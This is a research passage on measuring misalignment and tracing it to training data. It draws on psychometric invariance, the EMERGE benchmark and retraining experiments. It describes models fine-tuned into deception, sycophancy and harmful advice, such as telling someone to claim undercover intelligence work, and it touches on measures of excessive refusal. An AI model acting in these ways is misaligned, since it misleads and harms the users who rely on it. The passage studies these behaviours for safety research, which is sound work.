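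Pradhan and colleagues used Gopher to look for a single edit that could be applied to everyone in a subset. On German Credit, editing the records of older women to describe younger men reduced the statistical parity gap by 42%, compared with 55.2% for deleting them. On Stop-Question-Frisk, editing one subset reduced the gap by 13.7%, compared with 8.2% for deleting it. The same records can therefore appear more or less responsible under one criterion, depending on whether the developer plans to delete or edit them.

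## Measurement invariance and what it requires of an attribution

Researchers who trace unfairness or misalignment to training data compare a metric between two models, one trained with the data and one without. They treat the difference as a change in the construct, meaning the unfairness or misalignment that the metric is supposed to measure. This works only if the metric measures the construct in the same way in both models. Psychometricians, who study psychological and educational tests, call this property measurement invariance. It holds when members of different groups who have the same amount of the construct also have the same distribution of scores. Psychometricians usually test it between groups of people, such as men and women answering the same questionnaire, but the groups could also be models trained on different data.

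### The factor model and the levels of invariance

The standard tests assume that the score on each item depends on the construct in a straight line:

**x = τ + λη + ε**

Here x is the score on one item and η is the amount of the construct. The loading λ is the rise in the score per unit of the construct, and the intercept τ is the expected score when the construct is zero. The residual ε covers everything else that affects the score and averages zero. For example, the questionnaire item "I worry about things" is meant to measure neuroticism. If people in one country admit to worrying more readily than equally neurotic people in another, the item has a higher intercept there. If a poor translation makes the item vaguer, the item has a lower loading in that language.

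Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the definition that William Meredith published in 1993: for any amount of the construct, the distribution of scores must not depend on the group. In the factor model, this means equal loadings, intercepts and residual variances. Researchers usually test these one level at a time, and each level permits more comparisons:

| Level | What must be the same in each group | What researchers can then compare |
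|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which construct | Only the structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | How strongly the construct relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ | Average amounts of the construct |
| Strict | Also the variances of the residuals ε | The chances that individuals with equal amounts of the construct pass a cut-off |

Researchers usually test measurement invariance with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the factor model to all the groups at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then forcing them to be equal and checking how much worse the model fits. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), an applied study of water and energy saving, accepts a level of invariance if three measures of fit each change by no more than 0.01.

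*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tests all four levels on questionnaire answers from men and women simulated by a language model. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.954 at the configural level, 0.953 at the metric level (equal loadings), 0.932 at the scalar level (equal intercepts) and 0.931 with equal residual variances. By the 0.01 rule, the questionnaire passes at the metric level and fails at the scalar level, so a difference between the average scores of the simulated men and women might not reflect a difference in the construct. *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, which re-analyses minority groups' results on an intelligence test, warns that many researchers think equal loadings are enough and so can overlook bias in the intercepts.

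For right-or-wrong questions, the corresponding test looks for differential item functioning, where an item is harder for one group than for equally able members of another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applied it with language models as the test-takers and the language of the questions as the group. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, an average of 48% of items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average was 32%. Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

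### A lower score with no change in the construct

The application of the factor model to attribution that follows is this reference's own argument. Let τ, λ and η describe the model trained on all the data, and τ′, λ′ and η′ the model trained without the implicated data. If researchers average over enough answers and training runs for the residuals to cancel, the change in the score is

**x′ − x = λ(η′ − η) + η′(λ′ − λ) + (τ′ − τ)**

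Only the first term is a change in the construct. The second is a change in how strongly the metric responds to it, and the third is a change in the intercept.

Suppose a metric of harmful advice has a loading of 40, and the original and retrained models have the same tendency to give such advice, η = 0.5. The intercept is 10 for the original model and 4 for the retrained one, so the score falls from 10 + 20 = 30 to 4 + 20 = 24. A developer would conclude that the deleted data had caused a fifth of the harmful advice, although the tendency to give it had not changed.

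A score of 24 could also mean that η fell to 0.35, or that the loading fell to 28. If η falls to 0.35 while the intercept rises to 16, however, the score stays at 30, and the retraining check misses data that contributed to the harm.

Deleting data can change the intercept or the loading by changing the style of the answers. If the deleted examples were long, the retrained model may write shorter answers, giving a judge less to object to. If they were blunt, the retrained model may hedge more, and a judge may give a milder score to "you could consider resigning without notice" than to "resign without notice". If retraining makes some of the worst answers incoherent, the usual misalignment rate falls because it excludes incoherent answers.

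Refusals are a harder case. If the retrained model refuses one test question in five and scores zero on each refusal, its score is 0.8 × 30, again 24. The loading has fallen from 40 to 32 and the intercept from 10 to 8, but the model's advice when it does answer is as bad as before. This is a real improvement if the construct is the amount of harmful advice that reaches users, but it may not be if the construct is the model's tendency to give harmful advice when it answers. The developer has to choose between these constructs before interpreting the score.

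The same problem affects influence scores. If a training example gets a little extra weight w, its influence on the metric is

**dx/dw = λ · dη/dw + η · dλ/dw + dτ/dw**

With a loading of 40, an example that only raises η, at a rate of 0.1, gets a score of 4. An example that only raises the intercept, at a rate of 6, gets a score of 6, so it ranks higher despite having no effect on the construct. Neither an exact calculation nor the retraining check would reveal this, because both use the same metric.

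### What could separate the terms

A single metric gives two average scores, 30 and 24, which are not enough to determine six unknowns. More training runs make the averages more precise but do not separate the unknowns. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that a benchmark score samples one facet of a capability and does not define it.

Several metrics of the same construct can help, because a change in the construct should affect all of them in proportion to their loadings. Suppose four metrics of harmful advice have loadings of 40, 20, 20 and 10. If η fell by 0.15, they should fall by 6, 3, 3 and 1.5. If only the first one falls, it is more likely that its own intercept or loading changed. This requires that the metrics measure the same construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the usual requirement,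 that measures of one construct should correlate more with each other than with measures of other constructs.

To estimate the loadings, researchers would have to train many models with the implicated data and many without it, and compute every metric on every model. Each trained model would correspond to one person taking a test, and each data condition to a group of people. Four metrics in two conditions give 28 means, variances and covariances. A measurement model with equal loadings and intercepts across conditions has 18 unknowns, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom for testing it.

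Even with this design, researchers cannot distinguish a fall in the construct from a fall in all four intercepts in proportion to the loadings. The intercepts could fall this way if one judge scored all four metrics and gave milder scores to hedged answers. The metrics therefore need different weaknesses, so researchers might combine a judge's scores with multiple-choice questions and experts' ratings.

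The design would also require many models in each condition. With 12 per condition, as in the career advice experiment, an observed correlation of 0.5 between two metrics has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.83, which is too wide to tell whether loadings differ. With 100, the interval is about 0.34 to 0.63. The models within each condition also have to differ in the construct, because the loadings are estimated from that variation. If they differ only in their random seeds, researchers may also need to vary the amount of bad advice.

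More direct experiments could take less effort. Sühr and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers can intervene on what they measure in ways that psychologists cannot. A developer who suspects hedging could add hedges to existing answers, leave the advice unchanged and see whether the judge's scores fall. The developer could also collect answers from both models that experts consider equally harmful and check whether the judge scores them equally. These experiments test the judge, but not whether the prompts bring out the construct equally well in both models.

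No study seems to have tested invariance between models trained with and without particular data. The closest is *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), in which language models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as simulated people. When four models received only demographic information about those people, 16 to 22 items had significantly different loadings in each pair of models. But these models came from different developers, so they differed from each other far more than two models whose fine-tuning data differs by a fifth would.

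Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume invariance between models fine-tuned on different data. They note that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so fine-tuning a model on law could raise its average score without making it more generally intelligent. On those two subjects alone, a gain of 10 points in law would outweigh a loss of 50 points in chemistry. Lin (2026) says in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that researchers may need to establish invariance before they interpret score differences between models, or between versions of one model, as differences in the construct.

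### Evidence from personality tests

Sühr and colleagues compared how people and GPT-4 respond to a personality item, designed for people, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6%.

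This is more an illustration than a formal test, because Sühr and colleagues compared the loadings from two principal component analyses without testing whether the difference was significant. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They acknowledge that treating repeated runs of one model as a population is disputable.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) treated each of 56 models as one respondent. Personality questionnaires contain forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A neurotic person tends to agree with the first and disagree with the second, whereas a respondent who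 simply favours high numbers agrees with both.

Let θ be a respondent's trait, b their bias towards high numbers and m the midpoint of the scale. The expected average answer is θ + b on the forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on the reverse-keyed ones. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two averages across respondents is the variance of b minus the variance of θ, so it is negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in the bias.

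For the five traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among about 21,000 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the 56 models. Meyer and colleagues calculate that response bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% of the variation between models.

The next analysis covered 29 instruments, including questionnaires about risk and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The more evenly an instrument mixed forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models' answers were. Across instruments, this correlation was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with almost no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, was between 0.85 and 0.96. Psychologists would normally take such values as a sign of good measurement.

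In the factor model, this bias shifts the intercepts, and retraining could change it. Suppose a developer tests sycophancy by showing a model weak essays and asking about them. The flattering answer is yes to half of the questions ("Is my essay good?") and no to the other half ("Is my essay weak?"). The original model says yes to 70% of the first kind and 50% of the second, and the retrained model to 60% and 40%. A developer who used only the first kind might conclude that sycophancy had fallen by 10 points. But Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait as half the difference between the two rates, which is 10 points for both models, so the retrained model is equally sycophantic by this measure and just says yes less often.

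The problem is smaller in more capable models. The average size of the bias was 0.48 in the open-weight models, 0.23 in the ten proprietary models, and 0.09 for the average person. Meyer and colleagues tested the proprietary models in April and May 2026. All these instruments also use fixed answer options, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges that score free text.

Writing questions specifically for language models doesn't remove the difficulty. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) asked models about tendencies such as sycophancy and excessive refusal, with about half of the direct statements reverse-keyed. The models' self-descriptions still did not match their behaviour well.

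*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which measured the cultural values of 20 models, provides more encouraging evidence. Changing the role, topic or other details of the test shifted the scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept much the same rank order. An attribution compares two models on the same prompts, so a shift that affects both equally cancels out. However, two versions of one model may differ by only a few points, so a small shift that affects them unequally could still reverse their order.

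### Whether invariance asks too much

Psychometricians disagree about how much invariance a comparison needs. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, considers the full definition too restrictive and reports a general view that scalar invariance is enough in practice. Meredith held that comparing individuals requires strict invariance. On the general view, scalar invariance would be enough for an attribution that compares averages over many training runs. A developer who trains only one model in each condition is comparing individuals, and so would need strict invariance on Meredith's view.

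Some researchers accept partial invariance, in which only some of the items have equal intercepts. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* cites advice that two such items per construct are enough to compare averages, and a simulation in which inferences stayed unbiased with up to 80% of items non-invariant. This would help developers who have only a few sound metrics, but they would still have to know which ones were sound, and a shift shared by several metrics could mislead them.

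Researchers who use surveys to compare values between countries disagree about how much non-invariance matters. The political scientist Christian Welzel and co-authors argue that researchers overstate the problem. In their view, an index can be valid if it relates to other facts about countries as theory predicts, even when its items fit together differently in each country. Critics reply that the bias itself may produce such relations. Applied to attribution, Welzel's approach would mean checking whether the retrained model also does less harm in situations the metric did not cover. The critics' reply applies here too, because a model that has only learned to hedge might score better everywhere.

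Part of the disagreement is about whether a construct causes the item scores or is a weighted sum of them. Sühr and colleagues call the first kind reflective and the second formative. Neuroticism is supposed to be reflective. A misalignment rate that covers burning cooking oil, scuba diving and ruling the world could be formative, since these harms need not have a common cause. The factor model would then be the wrong test. But the developer would have to justify each question's weight, and the judge would still have to give the same answer the same score whichever model wrote it.

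Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, makes the opposite complaint, that researchers test too little. They often accept the configural model without properly testing it, so at later levels they may be comparing the parameters of a model that was already wrong.

### Invariant measurement and unequal errors

Even an invariant test can make errors at different rates in different groups. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, prove that if two groups differ in their average amount of the construct, an invariant test with one cut-off cannot select from both with equal accuracy. Their basic result assumes normal distributions with equal spread. The group with more of the construct then has the higher true positive rate and positive predictive value, while the other group has the higher true negative rate and negative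 predictive value (the share of rejections that are correct). In simulations with groups one standard deviation apart, true positive rates differed by 5 to 10 percentage points, and positive predictive values by as much as 20 when the test was less reliable.

One of their numerical examples can be adapted to a judge. Suppose the judge misses 16% of mildly harmful answers and 2% of severely harmful ones, whichever model wrote them. If 80% of the original model's harmful answers are severe, the judge misses about 5% of its harmful answers. If retraining reduces the severe share to 20%, the judge misses about 13%, because more of the harmful answers are now close to the cut-off. If 40% of each model's answers are harmful, the judge correctly flags about 38% of the original model's answers and 35% of the retrained model's. The flagged share falls by three points because the harmful answers are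 milder, even though they are just as common.

Checking whether a judge scores equally harmful answers the same way, whichever of the two models wrote them, is therefore a better way for a developer to validate it than requiring equal error rates on both models. If deleting the data reduced the harm, an invariant judge would probably have unequal error rates.

Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, correct part of the 2008 result. When the groups also differ in spread, the original paper had the inequalities for the true negative rate and the negative predictive value the wrong way round. They also show that the conflict does not depend on normal distributions or a linear test. The chance of acceptance must rise with the construct, and the groups' distributions must share a shape from a broad family that includes the uniform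 and exponential distributions. (With an exponential upper tail, the true positive rates can be equal, but the positive predictive values still differ.)

According to Borsboom and colleagues, Roger Millsap proved in 1997 that, except in unusual cases, an invariant test cannot predict a later outcome with the same regression line in both groups. This is because every score contains some error, so the best estimate of a person's level on the construct lies between their score and their group's average.

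Sočan's formula gives the size of the effect when the construct is estimated from a total score. If two groups' averages on the construct differ by κ, and the construct explains a share ω of the score variance in each group, then people from different groups with equal scores differ by κ(1 − ω) in their expected amount of the construct. Suppose retrained models are on average one standard deviation less harmful than the originals, and ω is 0.8. A retrained model should then be 0.2 standard deviations less harmful than an original with the same score. If a developer uses the scores to predict harm after release, a single formula for both kinds of model will be wrong for at least one kind.

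Borsboom and colleagues would give up equal prediction and keep invariant measurement, partly because test designers can sometimes make predictions equal by adding items biased against the lower-scoring group.

These results resemble the fairness theorems but, as Heesen and Romeijn explain, rest on a stronger assumption. The fairness theorems concern a yes-or-no outcome and leave a choice between equal error rates and equal predictive values. Borsboom and colleagues consider a continuous construct and require a test to treat groups equally at every level of it. If the groups differ in average but not in spread, an imperfect test that meets this requirement generally has neither equal error rates nor equal predictive values.

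## Do measures of misalignment agree with one another?

If misalignment is a single property, a developer using any sound measure of it should identify roughly the same training data as responsible, but if it is a collection of separate behaviours, the data that looks responsible will depend on which behaviours the measure covers. The most direct evidence comes from EMERGE, a benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built to replace the usual misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviours. These are abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy and CBRN risk (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons).

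Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, such as insecure code, wrong financial advice and sycophantic replies. They tested the resulting 104 models on 3,202 prompts, about 400 for each behaviour, leaving out prompts on the subject of a model's own training data. Two judges from different developers scored the answers, using a separate rubric for each behaviour. If r is the share of answers that show a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the share afterwards, the shift is

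**Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)**

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that every answer now shows the behaviour.

Each dataset also had a benign control, which in 12 of the 13 cases used the same prompts with good answers. The average shift was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls, so most of the change came from the harmful answers rather than from the prompts or the fine-tuning itself.

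### What the usual rate detects

The usual misalignment rate is often based on just eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues computed this rate for all 104 models with the same judges and threshold. It tracked the overall size of the change well, correlating at 0.84 with the average shift across behaviours. Pairs of models with identical rates had average shifts that differed by a median of 0.041, compared with 0.243 for pairs with different rates.

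But the rate left 40.5% of the variance in the behaviour profiles unexplained, and a longer version with 56 questions still left 35.8%. In 68% of the 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The largest difference within a pair had a median of 0.28, four times what resampling the prompts would produce. These findings are compatible with the high correlation because a shift of 0.28 in one behaviour changes the average of eight by only 0.035.

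Many of the identical rates are probably at or near zero, since about 52 models with the same rate would form that many pairs. The eight questions detected almost nothing in such models, so part of the problem is that the questions miss small changes. The profiles of five models with rates between 0.45 and 0.48 overlapped substantially, although models that misbehave this much also have less room to differ.

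EMERGE's formula for shifts also magnifies some of the differences. Deception accounts for 63% of the cases where the largest difference exceeded 0.20. Before fine-tuning, the models already answered 40% to 70% of the deception prompts deceptively, so the formula divides their changes by a small number. For Gemma 4 31B, which started at 70%, a rise of 6 percentage points counts as a shift of 0.20.

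### Which datasets look responsible

Ranking whole datasets by the harm they cause is the coarsest form of training data attribution. It involves no influence estimates, because every figure comes from models that Domingues and colleagues actually trained. The two measures still disagree, as these averages over the eight models show:

| Dataset | Usual misalignment rate | Shift in EMERGE |
|---|---|---|
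| Insecure code | 0.00 | 0.18 in discrimination |
| Wrong mathematics | 0.00 | 0.31 in deception |
| Hallucinated answers | 0.08 | 0.31 on average |
| Sycophantic replies | 0.17 | 0.33 on average |
| Wrong financial advice | 0.18 | Under 0.16 on average |

The insecure code dataset led to the discovery of emergent misalignment, yet a developer who relied on the usual rate here would conclude that it was harmless. A developer who had to drop one of the last two datasets would drop the financial advice if they used the usual rate, but the sycophantic replies if they used the average shift. Across all 78 pairs of datasets, the two measures give opposite orders for about 16 (21%).

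The usual rate describes a model after fine-tuning, while EMERGE measures a change. Domingues and colleagues did not ask the original models the eight questions. This weakens comparisons between models, but it should not affect the order of the datasets. Each dataset's rate is an average over the same eight models, so subtracting their original rates would lower every dataset's figure by the same amount.

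More seriously, the average shift does not cover the same behaviours for every dataset. For the sycophancy and hallucination datasets, it leaves out sycophancy, hallucination and CBRN risk. Across the benchmark, the five remaining behaviours shift about 20% more than the full eight. That explains some of the gap between these datasets and the financial advice, but not a factor of two. Each of the 104 models also comes from a single training run, so the ranking of datasets with similar scores might change in another run.

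The result for insecure code is weaker evidence than the others because its control, a set of secure code, uses mostly different prompts. Ministral 3 14B had an average shift of 0.275 after training on the secure code, while no other control produced an average shift above 0.090. Training on code of any kind may therefore explain part of that model's shift after training on insecure code.

The measured effect also depends on the baseline. Compared with the original models, the harmful datasets shifted deception by 0.429. Compared with the controls, the difference was larger, at 0.543, because training on good answers made the models less deceptive. The first figure estimates the effect of adding the dataset. The second estimates the effect of having bad answers in it instead of good ones, which is what a developer who plans to rewrite the bad answers needs to know.

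### One construct or several

Domingues and colleagues also used principal component analysis to examine how the eight shifts vary together. This method finds patterns of joint variation and orders them by how much variance each explains. The first component explained 77.5% of the variance and had positive weights on all eight behaviours. The second explained 9.8% and consisted mostly of deception, and the third explained 4.1% and consisted mostly of CBRN risk.

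The researchers summarise this as an effective dimensionality, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of variance. It would be 1 if all eight behaviours moved together and 8 if they were uncorrelated and varied equally. The result was 1.63, compared with 7.38 after they shuffled the behaviour labels.

We can learn little about training data from this result, although it looks like strong evidence for a single construct. Before computing the correlations, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile, which removed the differences between datasets. The remaining variation is mostly between models trained on the same data. For example, Ministral 3 14B shifted a great deal on almost every behaviour, while Qwen3.8 27B hardly shifted at all. If some models are easier to corrupt than others, the first component will be large even if each dataset causes a different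 kind of harm. Researchers would have to analyse the dataset averages to find out whether datasets differ only in how much harm they cause, and 13 datasets are few for that.

The two exceptions, deception and CBRN risk, are also in some doubt, because the judges agreed least with a human annotator on these behaviours. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 and 0.36 for the two judges on deception and 0.30 for both on CBRN risk, compared with an average of about 0.6 over all eight behaviours. These figures are imprecise, as they come from one annotator and about 22 answers per behaviour. The two judges agreed with each other much better, at 0.80 on average, so they may share some mistakes. Judge error could therefore account for part of what looks like a separate dimension of misalignment.

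### Scoring the same answers again

The misalignment rate for the same set of answers depends on how researchers score them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, rescored identical answers under different rules. For a model fine-tuned on a legal dataset, the rate was 26.87% when only answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned, and 42.00% when answers scoring exactly 30 also counted, because about 15% of the answers scored exactly 30. When they averaged over the probabilities that the judge assigned to each possible score, the rate was 32.71% under both rules.

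Changing the judge had a similar effect. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 3.72% to 8.02% on answers from a model fine-tuned to express unpopular aesthetic preferences. These preferences were harmless, as was a second dataset of correct answers with scatological themes. With the averaged scores, the rate was 5.88% for the aesthetic dataset and 4.52% for the scatological one, compared with 4.01% in earlier work that fine-tuned on deliberately misaligned code. A rate of a few percent therefore does not by itself show that harmful content in the training data is responsible.

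Attribution depends more on the difference between two misalignment rates than on either rate alone. Gupta and colleagues applied five scoring rules to both harmless datasets, and under all five the aesthetic preferences produced a higher rate than the scatological answers. But the difference varied tenfold, from 0.57 to 5.69 percentage points. If one team had scored the aesthetic preferences by the strictest rule (3.72%) and another had scored the scatological answers by a more lenient one (6.78%), the order would have reversed.

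Other work supports the view that rankings are more stable than effect sizes. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) rescored 75 training runs with five cut-offs between 20 and 40. Nearly every run reduced misalignment at each cut-off, but the average reduction grew from 1.6 to 6.7 points as the cut-off rose. The paper suggests that the training affects severe misalignment less. That may be true, but a lower cut-off also counts fewer answers as misaligned to begin with, so the reduction in percentage points would probably be smaller anyway.

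In EMERGE, the order of the eight models never changed by more than one swap of neighbours across 15 combinations of cut-offs for coherence and misalignment, and both judges put the models in the same order. The order therefore seems stable, but these models differ greatly in their average shifts. Two versions of one dataset, one with a few hundred examples removed, would usually differ much less, so their order might be less stable.

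Judges agree less on individual answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared two judges on 100 answers and found a rank correlation of 0.60. GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of the answers a score of 0 or 10, the ends of the scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 39%. Some methods use a judge's scores to weight the gradient of each answer, as Paulo and colleagues did with the career advice. With these methods, two judges that rank whole models in the same order could still weight the answers differently, which would change the ranking of the training examples.

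Domingues and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Craig Dickson that the misalignment rate is highly sensitive to the format of the answers.

### Measures of sycophancy

A single behaviour can also cover several different things. EMERGE's sycophancy prompts come from three sources. The shift from fine-tuning was 0.248 on questions about politics, 0.125 on factual questions where the user suggests an answer, and 0.005 on prompts where the user challenges an answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each of the other seven behaviours, all the sources shifted in the same direction.

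*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy in conversations that have no correct answer, such as those about personal problems or moral dilemmas. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on a list of statements. The researchers reduced 30 statements to eight, which fall into three groups: Uncritical Agreement (supporting the user's view without questioning it), Obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and Excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation).

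In the third study, a model with three related factors fitted the ratings significantly better than a model with one. One standard measure of the three-factor model's fit was slightly outside the usual limit until the researchers allowed two similar statements to be correlated. The three factors also shared a general factor, which accounted for 61% to 70% of the variance in total scores. Some of this overlap may come from the design, because the last two studies used one chatbot instructed to agree and flatter and another instructed to challenge the user, which made agreement and flattery rise and fall together.

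The three groups related to trust differently. People trusted a chatbot more if they rated it high on Excitement (correlations of 0.24 and 0.25 in the last two studies) and less if they rated it high on Obsequiousness (−0.26 and −0.34). Uncritical Agreement was unrelated to trust. If a developer removes data to lower the total score, the new model might be less obsequious, which would probably make users trust it more, or only less enthusiastic, which would probably make them trust it less.

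Rehani and colleagues then had three language models rate 838 conversations on the same scale, and all three clearly separated the sycophantic chatbot from the other. But they seem to have distinguished less well between the kinds of sycophancy. On the five-point scale, people rated the sycophantic chatbot only about 0.4 points higher on Excitement, while the language models rated it 1.9 to 2.2 points higher. For Uncritical Agreement, the gap was 1.2 to 1.8 points for people and 2.2 to 2.6 for the models. The language models may have formed an overall impression and applied it to every statement. A developer who used them as judges would then find that the three measures implicate similar data, because the judge had merged them. (People rated only a subset of the conversations, so the comparison is not exact.)

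Experiments on models' internals also suggest that sycophancy has separate parts. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguished sycophantic agreement (accepting a user's false claim), genuine agreement (accepting a true one) and sycophantic praise. To rule out ignorance, they used only questions the model could answer correctly when the user made no claim. They represented each behaviour as a direction, the difference between the model's average internal activations on examples with and without that behaviour.

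In the early layers of the network, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout. Some of that separation could arise because the researchers varied praise and correctness independently in the examples.

Vennemeyer and colleagues' intervention is stronger evidence. They added each direction to the model's activations as it generated answers, which changed the corresponding behaviour and left the other two almost unchanged. The result held in three models from two families. They conclude that reducing one form of sycophancy need not reduce another.

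This matters for attribution methods that use a direction in the activations as the metric, as Kowal and colleagues' method does. A direction for praise could identify different training data from a direction for false agreement, although two directions at right angles can still identify the same data. Vennemeyer and colleagues changed activations rather than training data, so their results don't show whether the identified data would differ.

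### Questionnaires and behaviour

Questionnaires take much less work to run, and their numerical answers are easy to trace to training data. But a model's answers about itself may have little to do with what it does. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on established questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in related tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were otherwise identical. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

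Questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as psychological theory predicts. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 17 models, and its 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.78. But questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour for all three constructs. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that gave less sexist or racist answers tended to behave worse in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised women for being warm and generous.

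Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions on sensitive topics trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. The answer format may also contribute. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one. The tasks may also have measured the constructs poorly, since each construct had only one task and the letters were scored with word lists.

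Questionnaires designed for humans might also fail because they cover the wrong traits. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* by giving 25 models 300 statements and scenarios about tendencies specific to language models. The models' answers formed five factors with very high internal consistency. Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended responses from the same models and had 151 people and three judges rate them on those five factors.

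People and judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was only 0.09. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so their unreliability doesn't fully explain the low figure. They were most reliable for Guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse doubtful requests, yet their correlation with self-description on that trait was −0.14. Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

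Here too, the models' rankings depended on how the questions were worded. Their rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07.

On Responsiveness, a broad factor for being a helpful assistant, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. The difference is barely statistically significant, and Contreras did not correct for the number of comparisons. If the difference is real, questionnaires and judges may share weaknesses despite their different formats, and a developer who checked one against the other would find good agreement and might wrongly conclude that both measured helpful behaviour.

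Both studies compare different models, whereas attribution compares versions of one model. A questionnaire that fails to rank 25 models from 17 developers could still detect a change that fine-tuning makes in one of them. Researchers could check this by giving the questionnaire to models before and after fine-tuning and comparing the change in scores with the change in behaviour. Without such a check, a developer who traces questionnaire scores to training data may find the examples that taught the model how to describe itself, and deleting them might not change its behaviour.

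## Language model experiments that remove the implicated data and retrain

Paulo and colleagues ran the retraining check on the model fine-tuned on bad career advice. They used several methods to choose a fifth of the examples to remove, and trained 12 models for each method.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random examples | About 45% |
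| Highest influence | About 40% |
| Lowest influence | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The rate differed by almost 15 points between removing the most influential fifth of the examples and removing the least influential fifth, which shows that the examples did not contribute equally. But removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate by only about a ninth, so a filter of this size would not make the model safe.

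Paulo and colleagues also sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a model on each group alone. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20 points. The misalignment rates for the eight groups in between mostly followed the influence ranking.

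Some of this influence reflects how strongly an example teaches bad career advice. Models trained on only the least influential fifth of the data gave bad answers to career questions just under 80% of the time, versus about 95% for models trained on all of it. So a metric of broad misalignment partly selects the examples that teach the narrow task best, not only those that spread the harm to other subjects.

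### Looking harmful and causing harm

WildGuard and influence scores define bad data differently. WildGuard's score depends only on an example's text, while an influence score also depends on which model trains on the example. An example can look very harmful but add little to the misalignment rate, perhaps because the model learns the same thing from hundreds of other examples.

The most and least influential examples differ in content. One of the most influential tells a customer service worker to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential tells a business analyst who wants to move into sales to read about negotiation, watch films about selling and practise on friends, which is closer to weak advice than bad advice. Paulo and colleagues had a judge rate the examples on five qualities, including wrongness, potential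 for harm and subtlety. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence.

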